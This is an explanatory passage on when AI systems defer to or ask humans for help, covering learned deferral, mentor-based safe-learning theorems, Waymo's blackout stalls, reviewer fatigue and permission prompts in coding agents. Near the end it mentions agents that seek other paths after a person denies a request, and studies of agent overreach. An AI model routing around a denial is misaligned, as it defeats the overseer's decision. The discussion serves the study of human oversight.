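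Most of the uncertainty measures did better. The simplest, which defers when the classifier's probability is close to 50%, worked on ordinary images but not reliably on noisy ones. SWAG did best. It uses the path of a network's weights during training to generate several plausible versions of the network, then measures how much their answers vary. A Bayesian neural network also worked on noisy images, but its uncertainty values were so small that setting a threshold would be impractical. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and compares the answers, was the worst of the five, and its accuracy fell as it deferred more often, even on ordinary images.

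This is good evidence that learned deferral can fail under shift, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable. The study covered two learned methods and one collection of images. It also scored only the images that the system kept, so it did not test whether doctors would have done better on the others, which is mainly what learning to defer is meant to account for. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) reports a newer learned method whose performance was robust across several datasets and types of corruption.

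Artificial noise is also a mild test. When Wundram and Baumgartner used photographs from a camera absent from the training data, no model classified them acceptably, so they did not compare deferral on those images. In that situation, it is sensible to stop using the classifier until someone has retrained it.

### Irreversible actions and the harm of delay

An irreversible mistake usually means a large L, and as L grows, the threshold q − c/L approaches q. With L = 2,000, q = 0.95 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.9495. The interruption then hardly affects the choice, and whoever is more likely to be right should decide. But the helper still has a 5% chance of making a disastrous mistake, so deferring has an expected loss of 101, including 1 for the interruption. A fallback that has a loss of 5 and keeps every option open is far better than an immediate decision by either the system or the helper.

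Delay can also do harm, and c should include that harm. Suppose a reply takes ten minutes and each minute of waiting adds 1 to c. With L back at 20, c rises from 1 to 11 and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.40, so a system that is only 50% sure should act without waiting. When Uber's software sounded its alert in Tempe, 0.2 seconds before impact, nobody could have responded in time, so q was effectively zero and deferring could not help.

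The need to act quickly often conflicts with the need for caution, as when a patient is getting worse and the treatment cannot be reversed. A system can sometimes ease this conflict by asking early and continuing with work that does not depend on the answer. These decision rules minimize only the expected loss of each decision, and guarantees over a lifetime of decisions require further assumptions.

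### When asking is better than deferring

Deferring to a person wastes what the system knows if the person knows something different. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni et al., 2025) gives an example with four equally likely diagnoses, each corresponding to a different combination of two yes-or-no facts. The system knows one fact from the patient's vital signs, and the doctor knows the other from talking to the patient. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two possibilities, so each is right half the time. Deferring replaces one guess with another, so no rule for deferring based on what the system knows can raise the accuracy above 50%. If the system asks the doctor for the missing fact, it is right every time.

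Pugnana and colleagues then tested the idea on about 4,400 chest X-rays that several physicians had labeled. Asking was no better than deferring when the simulated expert labeled an image only as healthy or not healthy. When the expert instead gave a probability for each of four conditions, asking was up to five percentage points more accurate. But the advantage was largest when the system asked the expert about 90% of the images, and the system and expert together beat either one alone only when it asked about at least 95%. The probabilities also came from the share of physicians who reported each condition, so part of the gain may come from having several doctors' opinions rather than from the more detailed answers.

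A system that asks also has to choose its question. Lin and colleagues describe a method that picks the question whose answer would most reduce uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the expected reduction outweighs the burden of the interaction. But this can select the wrong question, because a question's value depends on how much the answer would improve the system's next action. Suppose the coffee robot has four equally likely mugs to choose from. Asking which mug the user wants removes two bits of uncertainty, while asking whether the vase matters removes at most one. The robot should still ask about the vase, because the wrong mug is a small annoyance and a broken vase may be worse.

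Deferring is better than asking when the system could not use the answer, or when explaining the situation would take longer than dealing with it. It is also safer when the system cannot tell what it is missing. The coffee robot can ask about the vase only if it has recognized that the vase might matter. If it has detected only that the counter looks unusual, it should let its owner look and decide what to do.

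## Learning from a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

An agent can learn the risk of an action by trying it only if it can recover from the result. Suppose it has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to a state where it earns 0 at every later step, and it can never leave either state. Nothing distinguishes the two actions in advance, so the agent can only guess. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

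Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees assume that the agent can recover from any error. They essentially try every behavior and keep what works. This is reasonable in a video game that restarts after each loss, but in Heaven or Hell, an agent that makes a bad first move in a run of a million steps loses the reward from the other 999,999.

Some guarantees instead compare the agent's performance with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there earns a reward of 0.

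### Accurate answers or none

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learner that must either give an accurate answer for each input or output "I don't know". It receives the correct answer only when it outputs "I don't know". The chance that it ever gives an inaccurate answer must stay below a small limit set in advance, and the number of times it outputs "I don't know" must also be limited.

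One of their examples concerns a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who they are. With three patrons, Al, Ben and Cy, there are six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The learner keeps every pair that fits what it has seen, and answers only if all the remaining pairs agree:

| Present | Predictions of the remaining pairs | Answer | Result | Pairs left |
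|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al, Ben, Cy | 6 no fight | No fight | No fight | 6 |
| Al | 2 fight, 4 no fight | I don't know | No fight | 4 |
| Al, Ben | 1 fight, 3 no fight | I don't know | Fight | 1 |
| Ben | 1 fight | Fight | | 1 |

Each "I don't know" rules out at least one pair, so the learner can say it at most five times with three patrons and 89 times with ten. A learner that memorized the result for every possible group drawn from ten patrons could say it 1,024 times.

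The guarantee holds only if one of the pairs is right, so misspecification is a problem here too. Suppose that Al and Ben fight only with each other, and that Cy can calm them down. The first three evenings would go as in the table. The learner would then have only one hypothesis left, in which Ben is the instigator, so it would wrongly predict a fight when he comes alone instead of outputting "I don't know".

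Avoiding all errors can also require a learner to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose a machine runs only if certain switches among 40 are on, and a learner must find out which ones. A learner allowed to make mistakes can guess "it won't run" whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most 41 times. A learner allowed no mistakes could have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

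Li and colleagues wanted such learners mainly for exploration. In another of their examples, an agent chooses among three routes whose costs it doesn't know. An agent that fits a plausible formula to the costs it has seen keeps taking a route that costs 13, while one that recognizes it can't yet calculate the cost of another route tries that route and finds that it costs only 12. Exploring this way could be fatal in Heaven or Hell, so an agent that recognizes what it doesn't know still needs a safe way to learn it.

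### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor. At each step the agent sees its current state and may ask, and the mentor then shows the action they would take there. The agent never sees its rewards, so it learns only from these answers. The measure of success is regret, the expected difference in total reward when the mentor and the agent each start from the same state and go their own way for T steps:

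regret = E[mentor's total reward] − E[agent's total reward]

An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of T − 1. Both regret and the number of questions should grow more slowly than T, so that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking falls to zero.

This is possible only if answers carry over from one state to another, because in the real world an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*. If the agent in state s copies what the mentor did in state s′, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's own choice in s by at most

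L × (distance between s and s′)

where L is a constant. For example, advice about a 3-millimeter spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1-millimeter spot. The agent must be able to measure the distance to the nearest relevant earlier state. It must also know a set of possible policies that contains the mentor's, and that set must be simple enough to learn from.

The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which predicts the mentor's action, with a check for unfamiliar states:

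1. The learner predicts what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. The agent looks for an earlier unfamiliar state, within a distance ε of this one, where the mentor took that same action.
3. If there is none, the agent asks and copies the mentor.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random steps, to keep training the learner.

In Heaven or Hell, the agent has no earlier states to consult, so it asks on the first step and follows the mentor.

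### Why the agent ends up close to the mentor

The proof first bounds the added chance of disaster. If the agent takes a wrong action without asking, the mentor must have taken the same action in a state less than ε away, so the mistake adds at most Lε to the chance of disaster. The agent also makes a limited number of wrong predictions, because the set of policies is simple. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and 20 wrong predictions, the total added risk is at most 2%.

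A smaller ε lowers the risk but makes the agent ask more often. The number of questions is still limited, because a bounded region in n dimensions can hold only about 1/εⁿ states that are all more than ε apart. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), which shrinks faster than the number of wrong predictions grows, so the total added risk, not just the risk per step, goes to zero as T increases.

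It remains to turn safety into reward. The agent can earn less than the mentor by acting worse in the states it reaches, or by reaching worse states. Local generalization limits both, and regret comes to at most T + 1 times the total added risk. Apart from logarithms and constants, regret and the number of questions are each at most about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment with irreparable errors and no resets. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask the mentor about every one.

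The exponent is a serious limitation, however. Setting all the constants to 1 gives these limits on the share of steps at which the agent asks:

| Dimensions of the state | After a million steps | After a trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

These are upper limits, and an agent might ask for help much less often in practice, especially if it started with a good set of examples instead of knowing nothing. But when an agent's state takes 100 numbers to describe, the theorem guarantees little reduction in the mentor's work.

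Regret is also relative to the mentor. If the mentor walks into Hell, the agent can follow with a regret of zero.

### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has nobody to ask but can always abstain. The agent already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. For each new input, it either commits to following that policy or abstains for a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and when the agent abstains, it does not learn what committing would have earned.

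Again, the agent needs a way to generalize. Liaw and Plaut treat one input as completely familiar and assume that committing there earns a positive reward. They measure how unfamiliar any other input is by its distance from that one, and assume that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance.

Even then, no algorithm can always guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. Suppose every input lies at distance T. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose about LT. A single test could therefore lose as much as a lifetime of good results would earn, while never testing could miss out on a total reward of T.

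If inputs instead come independently from one fixed distribution, caution can succeed. The algorithm always abstains at distances greater than ln T from the familiar point. It divides the space within that boundary into small cells and commits in each cell until there is enough evidence, allowing for chance, that committing there does harm. When T is a million steps, the boundary is at about 14, so with L = 1 the expected loss from any single commitment inside it is not much larger than 14, which is small relative to the length of the run.

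The boundary depends only on the planned number of steps, so it does not move outward as the agent gains experience, and an agent with a longer future may take larger risks. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that for this reason no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense. A loss of 10,000 would ruin a run of 10,000 steps but hardly matter in a run of a billion. A longer run does not make a fatal crash acceptable, so the model fits large but recoverable losses better than deaths.

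### Preparing for the worst plausible hypothesis

An agent can keep several hypotheses about the world and prepare for the worst of them, instead of measuring distances between states. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent selects hypotheses from most to least probable until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these hypotheses.

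Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 60%, 37% and 3%. A new plan earns a reward of 0.9 under the first two and 0 under the third, while a familiar plan earns 0.6 under all three. An agent that maximizes its average reward chooses the new plan, which averages 0.87. A pessimist with β = 0.95 also chooses it, because the first two hypotheses cover 97% of the probability and the pessimist ignores the third. With β = 0.98, the pessimist also considers the third hypothesis, under which the new plan earns 0, so it chooses the familiar plan.

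Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent defers to a mentor when the mentor might plausibly earn much more reward, or when every plan has a worst case of zero reward. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring falls to zero.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose the true hypothesis is altered so that a certain event, if it ever occurs, ends all reward forever. Until the event occurs, the true and altered hypotheses make identical predictions, so no evidence can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the altered hypothesis stays on the agent's list, and causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore probably leaves it to the mentor to cause the event for the first time. Nobody has to describe the event in advance or know that it is harmful,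 but it must be simple enough for the agent's hypotheses to represent.

The drawback is that β must be very high. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a thousand and the altered one is 100 times less probable, β must be within one ten-millionth of 1 to keep the chance of failure below 1%. The agent will also avoid harmless novelties, because any new event could end all reward under some hypothesis.

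*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) achieves a similar effect more simply. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward of −L is also possible, where L is now a large number. Suppose L is 1,000 and a familiar plan reliably earns 0.8. A new plan that would otherwise earn 1 is worth trying only if the chance of getting −1,000 forever is below about 1 in 5,000. If the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

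Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent falls clearly short of its best mentor in only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions. But learning this way can also take a long time. With the published schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the agent look roughly 100 steps ahead, these random handovers alone would put a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 4% around step one trillion.

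### A guardrail that looks for harm

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio proposes similar caution for checking the actions of powerful AI systems, rejecting any action that a plausible hypothesis predicts would cause major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, an action that passes this check is safe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version, a system that pursues no goals of its own and estimates the probability that another system's proposed actions would cause harm.

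Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turn the idea into theorems. One of their rules multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, then relies on the hypothesis with the largest product:

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% | 0.0007 |
| B | 29% | 20% | 0.058 |
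| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The rule selects B and reports a 20% chance of harm, which is more cautious than the average of 6.8%. If C is true, 20% is still far too low. The theorem guarantees that the reported chance will be at least as high as the true one after enough independent observations, but it doesn't specify how many are enough. A system in a new situation may have very few.

Bengio worries most that the neural network generating the hypotheses will miss a plausible one. A missing hypothesis can make the system confidently wrong about harm, whereas including a false one only makes it too cautious. Drawing more samples would not reveal the gap, because the network hardly ever produces the missing hypothesis. Bengio suggests training the network on all the theories in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only what people have also missed. This would help more with dangers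 somebody has already described than with dangers new to everyone.

### How much the assumptions hide

The pessimistic methods all need the true hypothesis to be on the system's list. Cohen and Hutter can make this almost certain by including every hypothesis that a computer program could express, but no real machine can do the resulting calculations. A shorter list makes the calculations feasible but brings back the risk of misspecification. If the true hypothesis is missing, even the least wrong hypotheses on the list may predict no harm from a harmful action.

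Plaut and colleagues' agent needs an exact measure of similarity, though not a list of possible worlds. They compare this measure to a perfect out-of-distribution detector, and real detectors are far from perfect. Suppose the coffee robot represents a counter only by the positions of the mugs and ingredients. A counter with a vase on it is then at distance zero from the same counter without the vase, so the robot will not ask the mentor for help. Representing every object on the counter would fix this, but each added dimension weakens the limit on how often the robot asks. The guarantee is therefore useful only if someone finds a short description that includes everything that matters. Plaut considers it an open question whether standard detectors in effect measure similarity in a suitable space.

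Near misses are another problem for the assumption. As Plaut points out, a car that comes within inches of a collision is in almost the same situation as one that crashes, but the outcomes are completely different. A very large L could account for this, though it would make the guarantees weak. People learn a great deal from near misses, but neither the mentor theorem nor the one for abstaining uses them.

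The mentor has to act safely but does not have to spot every danger in the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter observe that we might trust a mentor not to stumble into a complicated disaster, even if the mentor could not recognize the sequence of actions leading to it. But the theorems also assume that the mentor answers every request before the agent has to act, including requests about situations the mentor has never seen.

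## The people who receive the request

Real mentors cannot always answer in time. There are only so many of them, and they can be tired, distracted or busy with someone else's problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark light as a four-way stop but, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars had a suitable rule and could usually apply it, crossing more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation caused trouble.

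According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, some lights had failed by noon, but for hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. A car that has asked for confirmation waits until someone answers, so some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total of 1,593 overstates the number caused by slow answers.

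*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the time on hold, including on one 53-minute call. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. That can be enough if the cars need help at different times. Suppose each car requests help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. On average 25 workers are busy, and the number rarely goes above 40. Now suppose 800 of the cars are in a blackout, and each needs a traffic light checked every ten minutes. Those cars alone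 make 80 requests a minute, but 70 workers can answer only 70.

The first calculation assumes that each car becomes uncertain independently of the others. But the cars run the same software, so a situation that makes one uncertain will probably make the others uncertain too. Similarly, if a website changed its layout overnight, thousands of copies of a language-model agent that all use it would probably become uncertain at the same time.

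Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That is a fair assessment of the driving software, but the rule for when a car asks for help was also part of the design, and it apparently did not factor in how many other cars were already waiting. Some of the taxis were also blocking one another, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy. Remote workers might have had to free them in a particular order, which is hard to do if the system treats every car as a separate case.

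Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out. Cars there "don't even need to reach out", Waymo's director of product management told city officials (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). One person can now answer the question once for the whole fleet. In latent-cause inference terms, the company attributes hundreds of observations to a single cause. But a mistaken instruction would also reach every car, so fleet-wide instructions need more checking than advice to one car.

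This change applies only to power cuts. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display on July 4, 2026. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. In both events many cars had the same problem at once, though overloaded staff may not have played a part in either.

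### When most alarms are false

On an ordinary day, the people on call have the opposite problem: novel cases are so rare that, as in the earlier example of an OOD threshold, false alarms far outnumber real ones. If one case in 1,000 is truly novel, and a detector catches 95% of novel cases and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, the chance that an alarm is real is

0.001 × 0.95 / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.019

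or about 2%. Catching every novel case would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag fewer than one familiar case in 1,000, a false-alarm rate about fifty times lower.

The result depends heavily on how common novel cases are at the time:

| Novel cases | Alarms per 1,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 59 | 16% |
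| 1 in 10 | 140 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 500 | 95% |

During an event that affects the whole fleet, the alarms are therefore mostly right, but there are ten times as many of them. The number of alarms is also useful evidence. If each of 100 cars raises a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, there will be about five false alarms at once, and almost never more than 15. Forty simultaneous alarms would be strong evidence of a common cause, even though a single alarm means little.

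A person who dismissed every alarm on an ordinary day would be right 98% of the time, and that experience would prepare them poorly for the other 2%. Frequent harmless alerts can also make users of programming agents less attentive. Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one of the prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

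The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers on a real project may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check. In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided case by case approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, so they stopped about 60%. The rate depends on the task and the prompt. In the initial sample, rules that people wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did.

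A detector's catch rate therefore overstates the protection it gives. If it catches 95% of dangerous cases and the reviewer stops 13.6% of those, the two together stop about 13%. If a more selective detector caught only 80%, but raised few enough alarms for the reviewer to stop 60% of the dangerous cases it caught, the two together would stop 48%.

Users' inattention can also mislead a system that learns from their approvals. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A system that took each approval as a sign of trust would learn to ask less often, even though its users had stopped reading the requests.

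### Taking over from a machine

Even a reviewer who reads the request may accept the machine's suggestion too easily, a tendency called automation bias. A reviewer who has to take control also needs time to understand the situation. An attentive driver in Tempe would have had two to four seconds, during which a car at 40 miles an hour travels about 120 to 230 feet.

Long periods with nothing to do make it harder to stay attentive. Mou and colleagues cite a test-track experiment by Figalová and colleagues, who recorded brain activity and found more fatigue and mental underload when a car drove itself under certain conditions. A remote worker is also at a disadvantage because they did not see what led up to the request.

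The system could reject bad advice, but designers should not rely on that without testing it. Every autonomous-vehicle company that US Senator Markey questioned claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. Markey's office (2026) says an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

Performance also changes over a working day. In a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms, specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Among 1,000 healthy women, false alarms would rise from 173 to 283. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses data in which radiologists' rate of correct recall drops from 78% to 66% once they pass a limit of sustained attention. If these figures were a helper's chance of being right, and an interruption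 were a twentieth as bad as an error, the deferral threshold would fall from 0.73 to 0.61.

Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that takes such changes into account. Its recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, uses the expert's recent results to adjust the rule for when to defer, whereas an ordinary system learns one rule and applies it all day. A simpler version learns a separate rule for each position in the sequence of cases. Both versions send fewer cases to the expert when they predict that the expert will do badly.

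The researchers first tested this on everyday photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of real annotators. One annotator became much less accurate after about 30 of 50 images. In a simulation of this annotator, the system and expert together were 90.4% accurate with an ordinary deferral rule and 93.7% accurate with the recurrent network. When the researchers replayed the annotator's actual answers instead, the gain was similar, at 3.8 points. For two steadier annotators, the gains were 1.8 and 0.8 points, and the 0.8-point gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

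In a simulation using chest X-rays, the radiologist tired during each day and partly recovered after a midday break. The average AUROC across 14 findings rose from 0.792 with the ordinary rule to 0.836 with the recurrent network and 0.837 with the simpler version. The fatigue pattern came from a study of real radiologists, but Mou and colleagues exaggerated it to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a hospital would probably be smaller.

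Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue rather than from observing the expert's results. Withholding all of those results lowered the recurrent network's performance on the photographs by at most 0.36 points. The results mattered more when the expert had an unexpected lapse. But the system receives results only for cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot detect when the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case occasionally to check for recovery.

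When an expert is tired, it makes sense for the system to keep more cases only if it can handle them. These tests used familiar kinds of images. When a case is novel, the system's chance of being right may have fallen further than the expert's, and a rested colleague or a safe stop would be better than either the system or the tired expert. Records of an expert's mistakes could also be used to monitor employees, a risk that Mou and colleagues acknowledge.

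### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures from real use. It covers Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, before Anthropic made automated checking the default. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

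Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, and the agent may need more correction later if nobody has checked each step.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reasons on each side were:

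| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
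| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Many of the agent's stops were for things only the user could provide, such as a preference or a password. Users most often interrupted because the agent lacked information or had made a mistake. At least some of these must be cases where the agent should have asked and did not. A language model sorted the reasons into categories. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

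How often a model asks for help is hard to interpret without knowing whether the person could have helped. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controlled this with a maze in which a model and a person each had a piece to move, and either piece could reach the target. On each turn, the model moved its own piece or gave the move to the person. Three models that could solve the maze alone gave the person the first move in about 80% of games where the person's piece was closer, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model, Command R, gave the person around 60% of the moves whichever piece was closer. The people were four of the researchers. The models could see the whole maze, so the experiment doesn't show that a strong model would recognize when it lacks information.

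### What a request should contain

Many requests leave out information a person needs to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that script run.

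Showing the effects of one action may still not be enough for people to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information they need may lie outside the action. For example, copying a customer list to a folder is harmless until a later step makes the folder public. This may partly explain why Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its permission prompts. A plan shows how the steps fit together, although it also gives people more to disagree with.

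If the coffee robot sends its owner the message "Move object 7?", the owner can only guess what it means. A better message would say what the robot saw, what could go wrong and what the robot will do if it gets no reply. For example, it could say that a glass vase stands in front of the coffee machine, that reaching around the vase might knock it over, and that the robot will leave it alone until the owner replies. The owner can read this in a few seconds. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether the user could undo the action. The same study found that more transparency doesn't always make supervision easier, so longer explanations are not necessarily better.

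It is harder to decide whether the request should include a recommendation. A recommendation saves time when the system is right, but it encourages automation bias when the system is wrong. In the maze experiment, no model let the person make the first move without also recommending a direction. If the system has detected only that something is unfamiliar, it has little basis for a recommendation and should show the person the situation first.

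A yes-or-no prompt is of little use when neither answer is right, which is likely if the situation falls outside the system's model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One lets a person approve or reject a proposed action, and the other returns control so that the person can change the details or add information.

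### Who should answer

The person who receives a request needs the relevant knowledge and the power to act on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers with expertise in the task and excluding anyone who would benefit from an approval. It also recommends moving reviewers between tasks to limit fatigue and having them regularly do the work without AI to keep their skills. A reviewer who has stopped practicing may become less able to handle the rare cases that the system cannot.

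Most of Waymo's remote workers can only advise the car, while a specially trained team in the United States handles crashes and other incidents. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only this team could move a stopped car. Dividing the work this way keeps experts free for serious cases, but it works only if urgent requests reach them quickly. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that San Francisco's fire department said at a hearing that firefighters could not always reach the company and that remote workers were sometimes unable to move the car. A state law requires companies, starting July 1, 2026, to let first responders reach a human operator within 30 seconds.

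The system doesn't always ask the people who know most. During the blackout, the city was already sending companies messages about streets to avoid. The city's emergency and fire departments later asked Waymo to connect these messages directly to its software, but at the hearing Waymo would not commit to that. With such information, the cars could avoid having to ask anyone.

### While the system waits

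A system that has asked for help still has to do something until the answer comes. At a dark traffic light, Waymo's cars waited. Waiting is safe for a few seconds, but a car that waits for many minutes can block an ambulance. On July 4, some of the stranded cars ran out of power and needed towing. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback that stays safe for as long as a reply might take.

One solution is to limit how long the system waits and decide in advance what it will do if nobody answers. For example, a car could ask for help as it approaches the intersection and, if nobody answers within 20 seconds, pull over where it blocks no one. Whether it should instead treat the intersection as a four-way stop depends on how reliably it can do that. An agent working on files has easier options, such as continuing on a copy or doing parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

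The system should not treat silence as approval, or respond to a refusal by looking for a way around the restriction. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for other paths after someone denies a request. This is useful when a file has moved, but not when the person wanted the agent to stop.

A fallback that works for one car can fail when hundreds use it at once, because the places to pull over fill up. The SFMTA has therefore asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with the size of their fleets, and to test those plans in exercises with the city's emergency services.

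## Measuring whether a system asks when it should

A system can fail to ask when it needs help, or ask when it does not. For the coffee robot, reaching past the vase without asking is a missed escalation, and asking about a new tablecloth is a needless one. Counting only the cups of coffee it makes would hide many missed escalations, because a robot that reaches past the vase without asking and happens not to touch it scores the same as one that asked. A test therefore has to record which situations called for a question.

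### Counting both kinds of mistake

When a system handles separate cases, researchers often plot its error rate against the share of cases it keeps. Suppose a system would get 20 of 100 cases wrong. It hands over the 20 it is least sure of, including 12 it would have gotten wrong. It gets 8 of the remaining 80 wrong, so its error rate falls from 20% to 10%. Handing over cases at random would have left the rate at about 20%. If the helper gets every case right, the 8 errors the system kept are missed escalations, and the 8 cases it handed over but would have gotten right are needless ones.

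An agent on a long task may need several pieces of information and can ask any number of questions, so a test has to count gaps and questions separately:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved by a question / all gaps

Low recall means missed escalations, and low precision means needless ones. Ask-F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

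*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) introduced Ask-F1 to penalize agents that ask about everything. In its example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps, so its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. An ordinary average would be 44%, but its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

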